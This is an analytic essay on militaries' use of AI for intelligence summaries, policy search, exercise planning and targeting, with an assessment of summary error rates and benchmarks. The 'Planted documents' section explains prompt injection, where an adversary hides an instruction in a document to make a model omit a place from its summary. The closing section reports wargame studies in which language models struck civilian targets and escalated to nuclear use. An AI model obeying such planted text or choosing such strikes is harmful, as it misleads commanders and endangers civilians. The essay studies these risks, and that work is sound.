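In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the NGA had begun to put a standard notice, "machine-generated GEOINT" (intelligence from images and maps), around products that no person had worked on. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the notice includes a matrix showing which steps were automatic, such as analysing the image or sending out the result. Software fills in the notice. The agency declined to release an image of it.

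These products start from images, though they are often mentioned together with AI summaries. The *Whitworth transcript* (2024) describes computer vision that detects objects and then sometimes produces "automatic findings and text". A fixed template with a number filled in could produce a sentence such as "six lorries at the north gate" without a language model. The NGA has not said how it writes the text.

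The matrix would be a useful model for labelling document summaries. A notice could state whether software had chosen the reports, extracted the facts or drafted the wording, and how many reports it had left out. An "AI-generated" label alone would not show whether the summary draws on 2 percent of the collection or all of it.

The CIA has gone further with written analysis. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) reported that the agency had used AI to produce a report with no human involvement. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Whether the report was the first depends on what counts as a report, because the NGA had already been sending out fully automatic products for at least ten months. Semafor doesn't describe the CIA report's subject or source documents.

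### Policy search with GAMECHANGER

GAMECHANGER, the Pentagon's search tool for policy documents, is the best documented of these cases, probably because the documents it searched were mostly unclassified and its code was public. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, built it with the consulting company Booz Allen and released it in May 2020. Brookings' *GAMECHANGER* traces the tool's history through interviews with the people who made and used it.

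Jacqueline Tame, the official who proposed it, wanted a tool for making decisions. A soldier in the field would enter the details of a mission, and the software would show which actions the rules allowed. After she moved to another job, the team instead built a search engine, which its members called a Google for defence policy. A program called a crawler collected the text of the documents, and a second program built an index that the software used to rank them for each search. The software also drew a graph of the documents that a policy cited. It did not summarise or combine what it found, so users still had to read the results themselves.

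Some official descriptions make GAMECHANGER sound more capable. JAIC's *Meet the Gamechanging App That Uses AI to Simplify DoD Policy Making* (2021) announced a tool that would compare a draft policy with every document in the collection and point out similar paragraphs and sentences. CDAO's *GAMECHANGER Slick Sheet* (2024) advertises "duplication/conflict analysis". Brookings, however, says that GAMECHANGER did not use AI to reconcile policies. These accounts are compatible if the tool listed similar passages and users decided whether they conflicted.

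Users told Brookings that GAMECHANGER saved them a lot of time. One estimated that checking the references in a set of policies took three hours by hand and ten minutes with the tool. This is plausible, but it is one person's estimate for one task. A developer's larger figure doesn't add up. The developer estimated that reviewing a single policy took seven hours in each of more than 50 organisations, or about 1,400 hours in total. Seven hours in each of 50 organisations is 350 hours, so the total would require 200 organisations or four rounds of review. The figure also includes all the time people spend reviewing, most of which a search engine would not save.

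The evidence on search quality is indirect. Users opened roughly 20 to 40 percent of the documents returned, and the number returned per search fell over time. Brookings takes the fall as a sign that results became more accurate. It could also mean that the software had begun to leave out relevant documents, and finding out would require comparing its results with a list that experts have made by hand. The collection, which drew on 53 sources, was also incomplete, and users could ask the team to add missing policies.

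The number of users is uncertain. Brookings says it grew from about 20 in 2022 to 21,000 in 2025, but the centre had already counted 7,000 users and 101,000 searches by October 2021. The figure of 20 may refer to the group that tested the earliest version.

On 26 June 2026 the Pentagon retired the application and began moving its more than 50,000 documents to GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. CDAO (2026) promised test access that day and the full service later in the summer. (The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.) Policy staff can now ask a question and get a drafted answer, which is closer to what Tame had wanted. When GenAI.mil opened, Google Cloud (2025) had suggested similar uses, including summarising policy handbooks and extracting key terms from statements of work, which describe what a contractor must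 do.

Before the move, Brookings had warned that general chatbots might produce policy documents with serious omissions, either because their collections lacked the right documents or because the models misread the Pentagon's peculiar policy language. Moving the documents helps with the gaps in the collections but doesn't necessarily stop the models from misreading the language. Errors can also be easier to miss in a drafted answer than in a list of documents. A policy officer with a list sees what the search found and opens the files, but a drafted answer can be wrong about a rule even when the search found the right document, and an officer who doesn't follow the citation won't notice.

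Many people may already be in this position. The CDAO says that 1.6 million personnel used GenAI.mil in its first six months and entered tens of millions of prompts. That is at most a few dozen prompts each, so most are probably occasional users. The office doesn't say how many prompts concerned policy.

### Lessons learned and exercise events

Armed forces write after-action reviews so that other units can avoid the same mistakes, but the reviews pile up in archives that few people have time to read. They are an obvious candidate for staged summarising or extraction, but there is little evidence that anyone uses a language model for this. Johansson and Riihonen list after-action reviews among the documents to summarise, but that suggestion came from Copilot, a chatbot. The Marine Corps now files its reviews through ODIN, the reporting app inside MSS, creating a collection that a language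 model could search. Its announcement covers filing the reviews, not analysing them. Extraction would be harder here than with sightings of lorries, because the cause of a failure is often a matter of opinion and two units may describe the same cause in different words.

NATO's use of MSS NATO to script exercise events and enemy reactions is better documented. The Joint Warfare Centre helped to develop a separate application for each task, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026). The events application drafts a storyline and a list of events, which planners then edit and can reuse.

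A trial during the exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026 came closest to the methods described above. A small team from the Joint Force Training Centre, another NATO training headquarters, gave an AI agent the exercise's reference documents and used it to help create events during the unscripted part. NATO does not say whether the agent received the full documents or searched them for passages. If it saw only a few passages, it could suggest an event that contradicts another part of the scenario, such as a ship sailing to a port that an earlier event had closed.

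In January 2026 an officer at the NATO Joint Warfare Centre said that automating the event lists "substantially reduces the workforce burden". Four months later the two training centres were still planning how to measure this. The measures they were considering all concern speed or effort: the time it takes to build an event list, the number of versions planners can produce, the delay in responding during an exercise, the workload of the staff who run it and how much content they can reuse. To assess quality, NATO intends to have planners and other experts review whether the events are relevant and the enemy's actions believable.

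## How accurate machine summaries are and where errors enter

Most figures that militaries have published about language models concern speed. Accuracy is harder to measure, partly because a test that catches one kind of error in a summary may miss others. A reader is also more likely to notice an invented weapon than a missing sentence about food.

### Kinds of error

The table uses the invented Velmora reports to show what each error might look like and at which step it usually arises.

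| Error | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | A guard tower that no report mentions | Drafting |
| Omission | Nothing about the aid agency's food | Retrieval, drafting, or any stage of a staged summary |
| Lost qualifier | "Possibly ammunition" becomes "ammunition" | Drafting, and again at each later stage |
| Merged sources | Lorries seen at site 4417 appear at site 4471 | Entity matching or drafting |
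| Double counting | Two reports "confirm" the depot, but one copied the other | Joining the data without provenance, then drafting |
| Outdated fact | The army "holds" a depot it left in 2020 | An old record, a wrong date at ingestion, retrieval or drafting |
| Planted material | An enemy's false report that the army has returned | Before ingestion; it takes effect in retrieval and drafting |

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) has examples of most of these, taken from chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Microsoft's Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden, correctly citing a 2023 news story that was out of date. A better search would have prevented that error, but it would not have stopped ChatGPT from naming Francis as the current pope, because the source ChatGPT cited already had the correct information about his death and his successor.

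Another answer said there had been seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", but that was the number for the UK alone. Perplexity, a search chatbot, found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. An intelligence staff would make the same mistake if it took "no reports of civilians at the depot" to mean that no civilians were there. A system that has processed 2 percent of the reports has especially little basis for that conclusion.

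### Planted documents

An adversary who expects software to process a document can put a false report in it. This kind of deception is much older than computers and fools human analysts too, but software can make it worse by counting five copies of the false report as five sources.

An adversary can also plant an instruction to the model in a document, for instance to leave a certain place out of the summary. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the user's request and the documents as one stream of tokens, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the request from the text to be summarized. When Johansson and Riihonen asked Copilot about handling military data, its answer listed prompt injection among the risks and suggested access control, fact-checking and monitoring. Access control is little help with captured papers or intercepted messages,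 because the staff deliberately collects text the enemy wrote. Developers can limit the damage by preventing the model that processes such material from sending messages or changing records.

### Faithfulness and coverage

Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the documents support. Coverage is the share of the documents' relevant facts that the summary includes.

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant facts included}}{\text{relevant facts present}}$$

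Suppose a summary contains 40 statements, 38 of which the documents support, and includes six of the ten relevant facts in the documents. Its faithfulness is 95 percent and its coverage is 60 percent. A summary consisting of one correct and relevant sentence would score 100 percent for faithfulness and 10 percent for coverage, so a model can improve its faithfulness by writing less. A summary that repeats a planted claim word for word is perfectly faithful, because neither measure depends on whether the documents are true.

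Coverage takes much more work to measure, because someone first has to find all the relevant facts. With 10,000 reports, that is the work the software was supposed to save. The result also depends on whether coverage is measured against the whole collection or only the reports that reached the model. If retrieval finds 90 percent of the relevant facts and the model includes 80 percent of those, coverage is 80 percent for the reports that reached the model and 72 percent for the whole collection.

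Small error rates add up. If each statement has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 40-statement summary has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of containing at least one error. If the system has a 90 percent chance of finding each of three key reports, it has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of finding all three.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often are not. If all three reports call the depot by the same unusual name, the search may well find all of them or none. The chance of finding all three could then be as high as 90 percent. However the errors are related, it can't be lower than 70 percent. The range for the 40-statement summary is much wider. If errors always came together, perhaps because the model had misunderstood one central report, only 1 percent of summaries would contain any, but those would be wrong throughout. If no summary had more than one error,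 40 percent would have one.

### Tests on single documents

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues conducted the first large study of invented content in machine summaries and found it in over 30 percent of them, according to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026). They also found that ROUGE, a common score based on the wording a summary shares with a reference summary, did not correlate with faithfulness. This makes sense, since a wrong date changes only one word, so it barely affects the score.

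Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval and for detecting hallucinations, runs one of the best-known current tests. In late 2025 it moved to a set of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and technology. Each model must summarise every article using only the text provided. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

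Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, hallucinating in 3.3 percent of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model in most respects, hallucinated in 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. If a summary has ten statements and the errors are independent, 10 percent per summary is about 1 percent per statement, so the rate in the worked example is realistic.

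In Vectara's test, models made more errors when summarizing longer and more technical articles. At an error rate of 10 percent, about 20 of the 200 group summaries in the Velmora example would contain something unsupported before the second stage began. The real number would probably be higher, because each group of reports is longer than the longest article in the test.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with broader tasks. People wrote requests for summaries, answers and rewrites based on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and automated judges decided whether the text supported each response. A long response can fail because of one unsupported claim. The table shows how successive models did.

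| Series | Percentage of responses judged accurate, in order of release |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4.1: 45.6; GPT-5: 69.6; GPT-5.1: 50.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 74.2; 3: 69.0 |
| Claude Opus | 4.1: 54.8; 4.5: 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4: 56.1; 4.5: 61.8 |

The margins of error are between 2 and 3.5 points, so the declines of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are probably real. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor at answering questions with web search (83.8 against 63.9 percent), which suggests that a model can get better at finding facts while getting worse at keeping to a given document. Grok 4 scored 54.7 percent. MSS now runs Grok, though not necessarily this version. Most of the people who made the benchmark work at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first.

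Gemini 3 Pro therefore failed about 14 percent of the time in one test and 31 percent in the other. The tests used different texts, tasks and judges, so neither figure is a general error rate for the model, much less its error rate on intelligence reports.

*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) cites studies suggesting that models may summarise the beginning and end of a long document more faithfully than the middle. If this also applies to a batch of 50 reports, the order in which a program arranges them could affect what the summary gets wrong.

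The best models of 2026 have nearly stopped inventing evidence for figures that a long document does not contain. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested for this error with 204 questions. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 scored 100 percent when it ran as an agent, GPT-5.5 98.1 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 percent. A model with a perfect score could still leave out an important figure.

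None of these benchmarks resembles an intelligence archive, which holds hundreds of overlapping reports that contradict one another. Cheng and colleagues also excluded tasks that needed expert knowledge or a judgement about an author's intentions, both of which matter a great deal in intelligence work.

### Lost qualifiers

A summary that drops "possibly" or "in two cases" still looks much like its source. Peters and Chin-Yee measured such changes in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they were based on. They checked whether the summaries had turned findings about particular patients into claims about patients in general, put past-tense results into the present tense, or turned results into recommendations.

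Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The number rose to 31 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of the same abstracts, 46 in DeepSeek's, 65 in ChatGPT-4o's and 89 in those of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly led to more broad conclusions. DeepSeek's count rose to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, worked much better, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7.

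Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest service. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries. This is a stronger result than the benchmark scores because it compares machines with people doing the same job.

The study did not establish that the broader claims were false. It counted changes of tense, which can matter in an intelligence report even if they seem minor. If a summary changes "lorries arrived at night" to "lorries arrive at night", it turns a sighting into a habit, and a planner might wait for the next delivery. A bigger limitation is that the newest models tested date from early 2025. The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, but this can't show how the models of late 2026 behave.

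### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested systems that search for sources and write the answer. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which assistant had written each one, DW (2025) reported.

EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20 percent. According to ASIS International, 81 percent of the answers had some problem when minor ones are included.

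The 45 percent is the share of answers with any significant problem, not just false answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31 percent of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, which raised the average considerably. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the average for the other three was about 35 percent.

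The EBU and BBC reported that 37 percent of answers in the BBC's part of the work had a significant issue, down from 51 percent about eight months before in a BBC study that used the same method. But these were public chatbots searching the open web. A military system might do better because a closed archive contains fewer satirical articles and partisan websites. It might also do worse, because journalists can check an answer about the pope far more easily than an officer can check one about a warehouse.

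### Intelligence and military text

Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published an error rate for the summaries in MSS. The closest evidence comes from cyber investigations, where analysts also have to work out who is responsible from incomplete, technical material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, describes one evaluation that split an analyst's work into triage, deeper searching and drafting a report. The models could produce structured drafts in the first two stages, but none could write reports that analysts would accept on who was behind a complex attack or on the attackers' infrastructure.

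The review's main criticism is that researchers often treat a drafted report as verified intelligence. None of the papers it covers measured whether AI support made decisions faster or more accurate.

Johansson and Riihonen did not count errors in their trial on a military mission report, but they describe a NATO research activity that stressed the need for language models to handle military jargon accurately. A general benchmark would probably not reveal a model's weakness with that jargon.

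### Analytic standards

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for US intelligence analysis. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain what they are uncertain about and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternative explanations and use all available sources. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so a benchmark score cannot show that a summary meets it.

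A faithful summary can fail most of these requirements. It might accurately repeat a document's statement that the depot stores ammunition but omit that the document is twelve years old and that its author never visited the depot. If the search passes only 2 percent of the collection to the model, it is also hard to claim that the result rests on all available sources.

The directive gives words of probability fixed meanings: "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. A model that changes "likely" to "almost certainly" therefore raises the stated probability. Changing it to "possibly" is also an error, and a test that looks only for contradictions would be unlikely to catch either change. A summary can also combine American reports, which use this scale, with reports from allies or informants who use the same words more loosely.

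The directive predates current language models and was written for analysts' products. It may not cover an answer that an officer gets from a chatbot and acts on.

### Citations, second checks and sampling

Citations let a reader check a statement against its source, which helps catch invented statements and lost qualifiers. They are less useful for catching outdated facts, as Copilot's correctly cited answer about NATO shows, and they don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no citation.

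A second model can check every statement, but it can also make mistakes. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), both specialised detectors and general models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. Cheng and colleagues compared one of their judge models with human raters on answers about images. The model caught about 78 percent of the contradictions that people had marked and wrongly flagged about 18 percent of the material that had no contradictions.

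Suppose a checker did equally well on single statements in a text summary. A 40-statement summary with a 1 percent error rate contains 0.4 errors on average, of which the checker would catch about 0.3. It would also flag about seven correct statements, which is more than twenty false alarms for every real error it caught. The reader might soon stop looking at the alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the checker would miss more errors.

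Giving the model more reference material may help only slightly. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the most common failure in all three models. Retrieval from a database of medical research raised the faithfulness score by 0.013. The gain was statistically significant, but scores of this kind normally have a maximum of 1, so few readers would notice the difference.

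Sampling is slower than the other two remedies, but unlike them it can measure the error rate. If analysts check 100 randomly chosen statements and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 percent. But at a 3 percent error rate, a 40-statement summary would have a 70 percent chance of containing at least one error. To lower the limit to 1 percent, analysts would have to check about 300 statements and find no errors.

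Analysts can also sample the reports the system left out. If retrieval passes 200 of the 10,000 Velmora reports to the model, they could read 300 of the other 9,800. Even if they found nothing relevant, up to about 98 relevant reports might remain unread. Sampling is good for comparing two systems or noticing that one has got worse, but it is much weaker protection against missing a single decisive report.

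### What machines find that people miss

People make these mistakes too. Peters and Chin-Yee note that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise, and they cite earlier research in which LLaMA 2 and GPT models outperformed people at summarising medical texts. Few armed forces have published error rates for their analysts' summaries, but it would be unfair to judge a machine's measured errors as though analysts made none.

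The case for machines is strongest when nobody would otherwise read the material. An analyst who had time for 200 of the 10,000 Velmora reports and picked them at random would have a 2 percent chance of seeing any particular one. An experienced analyst chooses much better than that, but can't pick out a report whose importance is apparent only from its text. A model that processes every report and recognises 90 percent of the relevant ones would be far more likely to find it.

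Errors also do less harm when the software points to documents instead of writing conclusions, because the analyst reads the documents and discards the irrelevant ones, whereas a wrong sentence in a summary may go straight to a commander. If the software wrongly marks 1 percent of the irrelevant reports as relevant, the analyst has to read about 100 unnecessary reports, or 80,000 words, which takes roughly a day.

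## How analysis becomes recommended targets and plans

Decision-support systems mainly recommend targets and courses of action. A recommended target usually comes with a weapon or unit to attack it. A course of action is a plan for a whole unit, such as how a battalion should take a hill. Both kinds of recommendation depend on joined records and summaries, so an error in a joined record or summary can end up in an order.

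### From a detection to a proposed strike

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to develop MSS through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. One evening that summer at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). General John Cogbill of the corps later said the aim was to "digitally pass those targets to a shooter", MeriTalk (2024) reported.

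Several targeting steps come between the detection and the message. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in Scarlet Dragon narrowed the possible targets to those they could lawfully attack, prioritized these and assigned them to firing units. In MSS, an analyst checks a vision model's label for an object and can look up other data about the place.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, the user selects a detected target and sees which aircraft, launchers or other assets could strike it. An algorithm can propose and rank these assets by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensors. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in March 2026 that the process used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right"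 between them.

Using one system probably prevents some errors because nobody has to retype coordinates, but each manual transfer also gave someone a chance to notice that a target looked odd. The three published ranking criteria all concern how to reach the target, so the software could rank every available aircraft correctly for a strike on the Velmora "depot" even if the building were a food warehouse. Public accounts give much less detail about how MSS ranks the targets themselves.

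### Generating and comparing plans

Several projects aim to automate planning as well. Drinkall reports that the Pentagon's Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril began developing in 2025, is meant to draft plans and orders and test them in automated wargames. The American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific are due to get it first. Evidence of automated planning in MSS comes mostly from demonstrations. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and gets proposed courses of action, but CSIS notes that the video illustrated planned features.

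*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) gives a detailed design for such software. Park works at South Korea's Ministry of National Defense and Kim at the country's defence research agency. They have not tested the design, but it shows where text would enter the process.

The process starts with mission analysis. A language model extracts the stated tasks, their purpose and any constraints from the higher headquarters' written order, which covers the situation, mission, execution, supply and communications. The model also infers unstated tasks. For example, an order to seize an objective may imply securing the road to it first. Park and colleagues say this step needs the highest precision, because a mistake here makes flawed plans much more likely.

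Other software maps the enemy's likely positions. It starts with a map of roads, rivers, high ground and weather, then places enemy units where they would be if they followed their doctrine, such as command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. It adjusts these positions to fit the real terrain and any sightings. A generative model then estimates where unseen units might be. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. If a later text summary includes only "three companies hold the ridge", a commander can't tell how many of the three anyone has seen.

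The software then generates plans for its own side. In the paper's simplified example, a battalion must take Hill 500 and a road against two enemy companies and a platoon, with most of another company behind them. Park and colleagues believe that current AI can generate all possible options if it has data on routes, the enemy and the battalion's forces. That claim seems too strong, since the software can't propose using a track missing from its map.

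Finally, a wargame simulates each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action. The software compares the plans by probability of success, expected losses and reliability, then recommends one and explains why. Park and colleagues want to replace today's rule-based simulations with a model trained on doctrine, historical battles and plans judged best in tactical discussions. Such a model might recognise conventional plans well but judge unusual ones poorly.

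The wording of an intelligence summary can change which plan is recommended. Suppose plan A has an 80 percent chance of success if the enemy defends the hill as expected and 20 percent if it does something else, while plan B has a 60 percent chance either way. If the enemy will "likely" defend the hill, and "likely" means a probability of 60 percent, plan A has a 56 percent chance of success (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so plan B is better. If a summary changes "likely" to "almost certainly", or 95 percent, plan A's chance rises to 77 percent and it becomes the recommendation. In a wargame that tests only the enemy's most likely course, plan A would be better in both cases, because its chance of success against that course is 80 percent and plan B's is 60.

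The table gives invented examples of how an error in a text could affect each step.

| Step | Text it uses | Error in the text | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a target | Descriptions of the site | The food warehouse is missing | Staff list the site as an ammunition depot |
| Setting its priority | Summary of the site's role | "May supply a rocket unit" becomes "supplies" | Staff attack it sooner |
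| Choosing a weapon | Notes on the building and people nearby | No mention of aid workers | A larger weapon, or a strike during working hours |
| Mission analysis | Order from the higher headquarters | "Keep the bridge intact" is missing | The plan destroys a bridge that later forces need |
| Predicting the enemy's actions | Summary of intelligence reports | "Likely" becomes "almost certainly" | The software recommends a riskier plan |
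| Briefing the commander | Summary of the comparison | The main assumption is missing | The commander doesn't know when to abandon the plan |

### Claims about speed

The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal, not the number of recommendations MSS already makes. Probasco reported that army leaders hoped firing units could make that many "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also calls it the "ultimate goal". NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) instead describes it as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe. None of the three names a unit that has done it. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

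The claim that about 20 people can do work that once took 2,000 also comes from Probasco's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, using MSS, had matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the earlier cell was supported by more than 2,000 staff.

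Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They studied how the military and its suppliers built MSS, and deliberately left out the details of the system and its use. The study therefore doesn't explain how anyone measured "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war.

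The two staff numbers may not cover the same work. According to the study, at least 21 companies helped develop MSS, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The 20 don't appear to include those engineers or the people elsewhere who maintain the databases. The software very probably saved a great deal of labour, but a ratio of 100 to 1 does not reliably measure how much.

According to CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from MSS in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before MSS. That is hard to reconcile with a statement from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command. He said, according to NDTV, that the campaign was twice the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If the 2003 attack was half as large without MSS, the tenfold increase must refer to something other than the number of strikes,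 perhaps the work of a single targeting cell.

At the DefenseTalks conference in September 2026, Stanley said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper reported. That is about 340 a day, which is consistent with a CSIS estimate, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. According to Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also gave a total of more than 13,000, including over 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which emerged during the fighting.

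Caine's breakdown implies that up to 9,000 targets, more than two thirds, were not of this kind. Staff had probably prepared many of them before the war, especially those for the first day. The number of strikes in a day therefore measures how fast the military could attack targets on its lists, not how fast software found them. Neither Stanley nor Caine said how many of the strikes depended on a recommendation from MSS.

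An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without saying which part of targeting the official meant. If language models save time only on writing up a target, the fivefold gain would not apply to vetting the target or flying to it.

### Speed and accuracy

CSIS also says that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no accuracy data for this. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Older tests reportedly found that Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. The models have changed since then, so these figures are not a guide to the present system,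 but they show that a tool can be much faster than people and still less accurate.

If the share of wrong targets stays the same, a faster process produces more of them. At an assumed error rate of 1 percent, a staff that approves ten targets a day would make a mistake about every ten days, while one that approves 340 would make three or four a day. Over 13,000 targets, that would be 130 mistakes. The real rate is unknown, and it can't be worked out from the number of strikes, which would include the school in Minab as well as a missile store.

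Speed can also improve accuracy. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so a quick strike is more likely to hit it, rather than an empty field or whatever has since moved there. Staff who spend less time copying data could spend more time checking it, but whether they do depends on what their commanders ask for. Probasco notes that the general who championed MSS judged its developers by how efficient targeting became.

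Her study contains some evidence that users watched for errors. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and the developers then improved the algorithm. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. But these were exercises with developers nearby, and a headquarters at war may not have an engineer to call.

Accurate strikes do not necessarily win a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, was more concerned about false assumptions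 that nobody challenges. He said that software that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error, and that a military can't tell whether its tools help unless it assesses the results afterwards.

### Experiments with language models in simulated wars

Researchers began to worry about language models as military advisers well before the war with Iran. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. The 2024 study is mainly of historical interest because nobody would choose GPT-4 for this work today, but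 later researchers have reused its method.

Drinkall adapted Rivera's simulation to test whether models respect the laws of war. In each simulation, a single model ran all six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each of three models.

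| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 percent of the time. That is still alarming, because the list described these targets as civilian. The only statistically significant difference in the average number of strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

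Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value based on three historical attacks, from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The models accepted more harm as the conflict went on, with the average value of their chosen targets rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. However, Drinkall acknowledges that a list of actions in which half were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group.

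In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

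At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options involving concessions, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of these were accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices further.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to staff work. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. Its share of wins rose from zero to 75 percent when there was a deadline. A test without a deadline would have made it look cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

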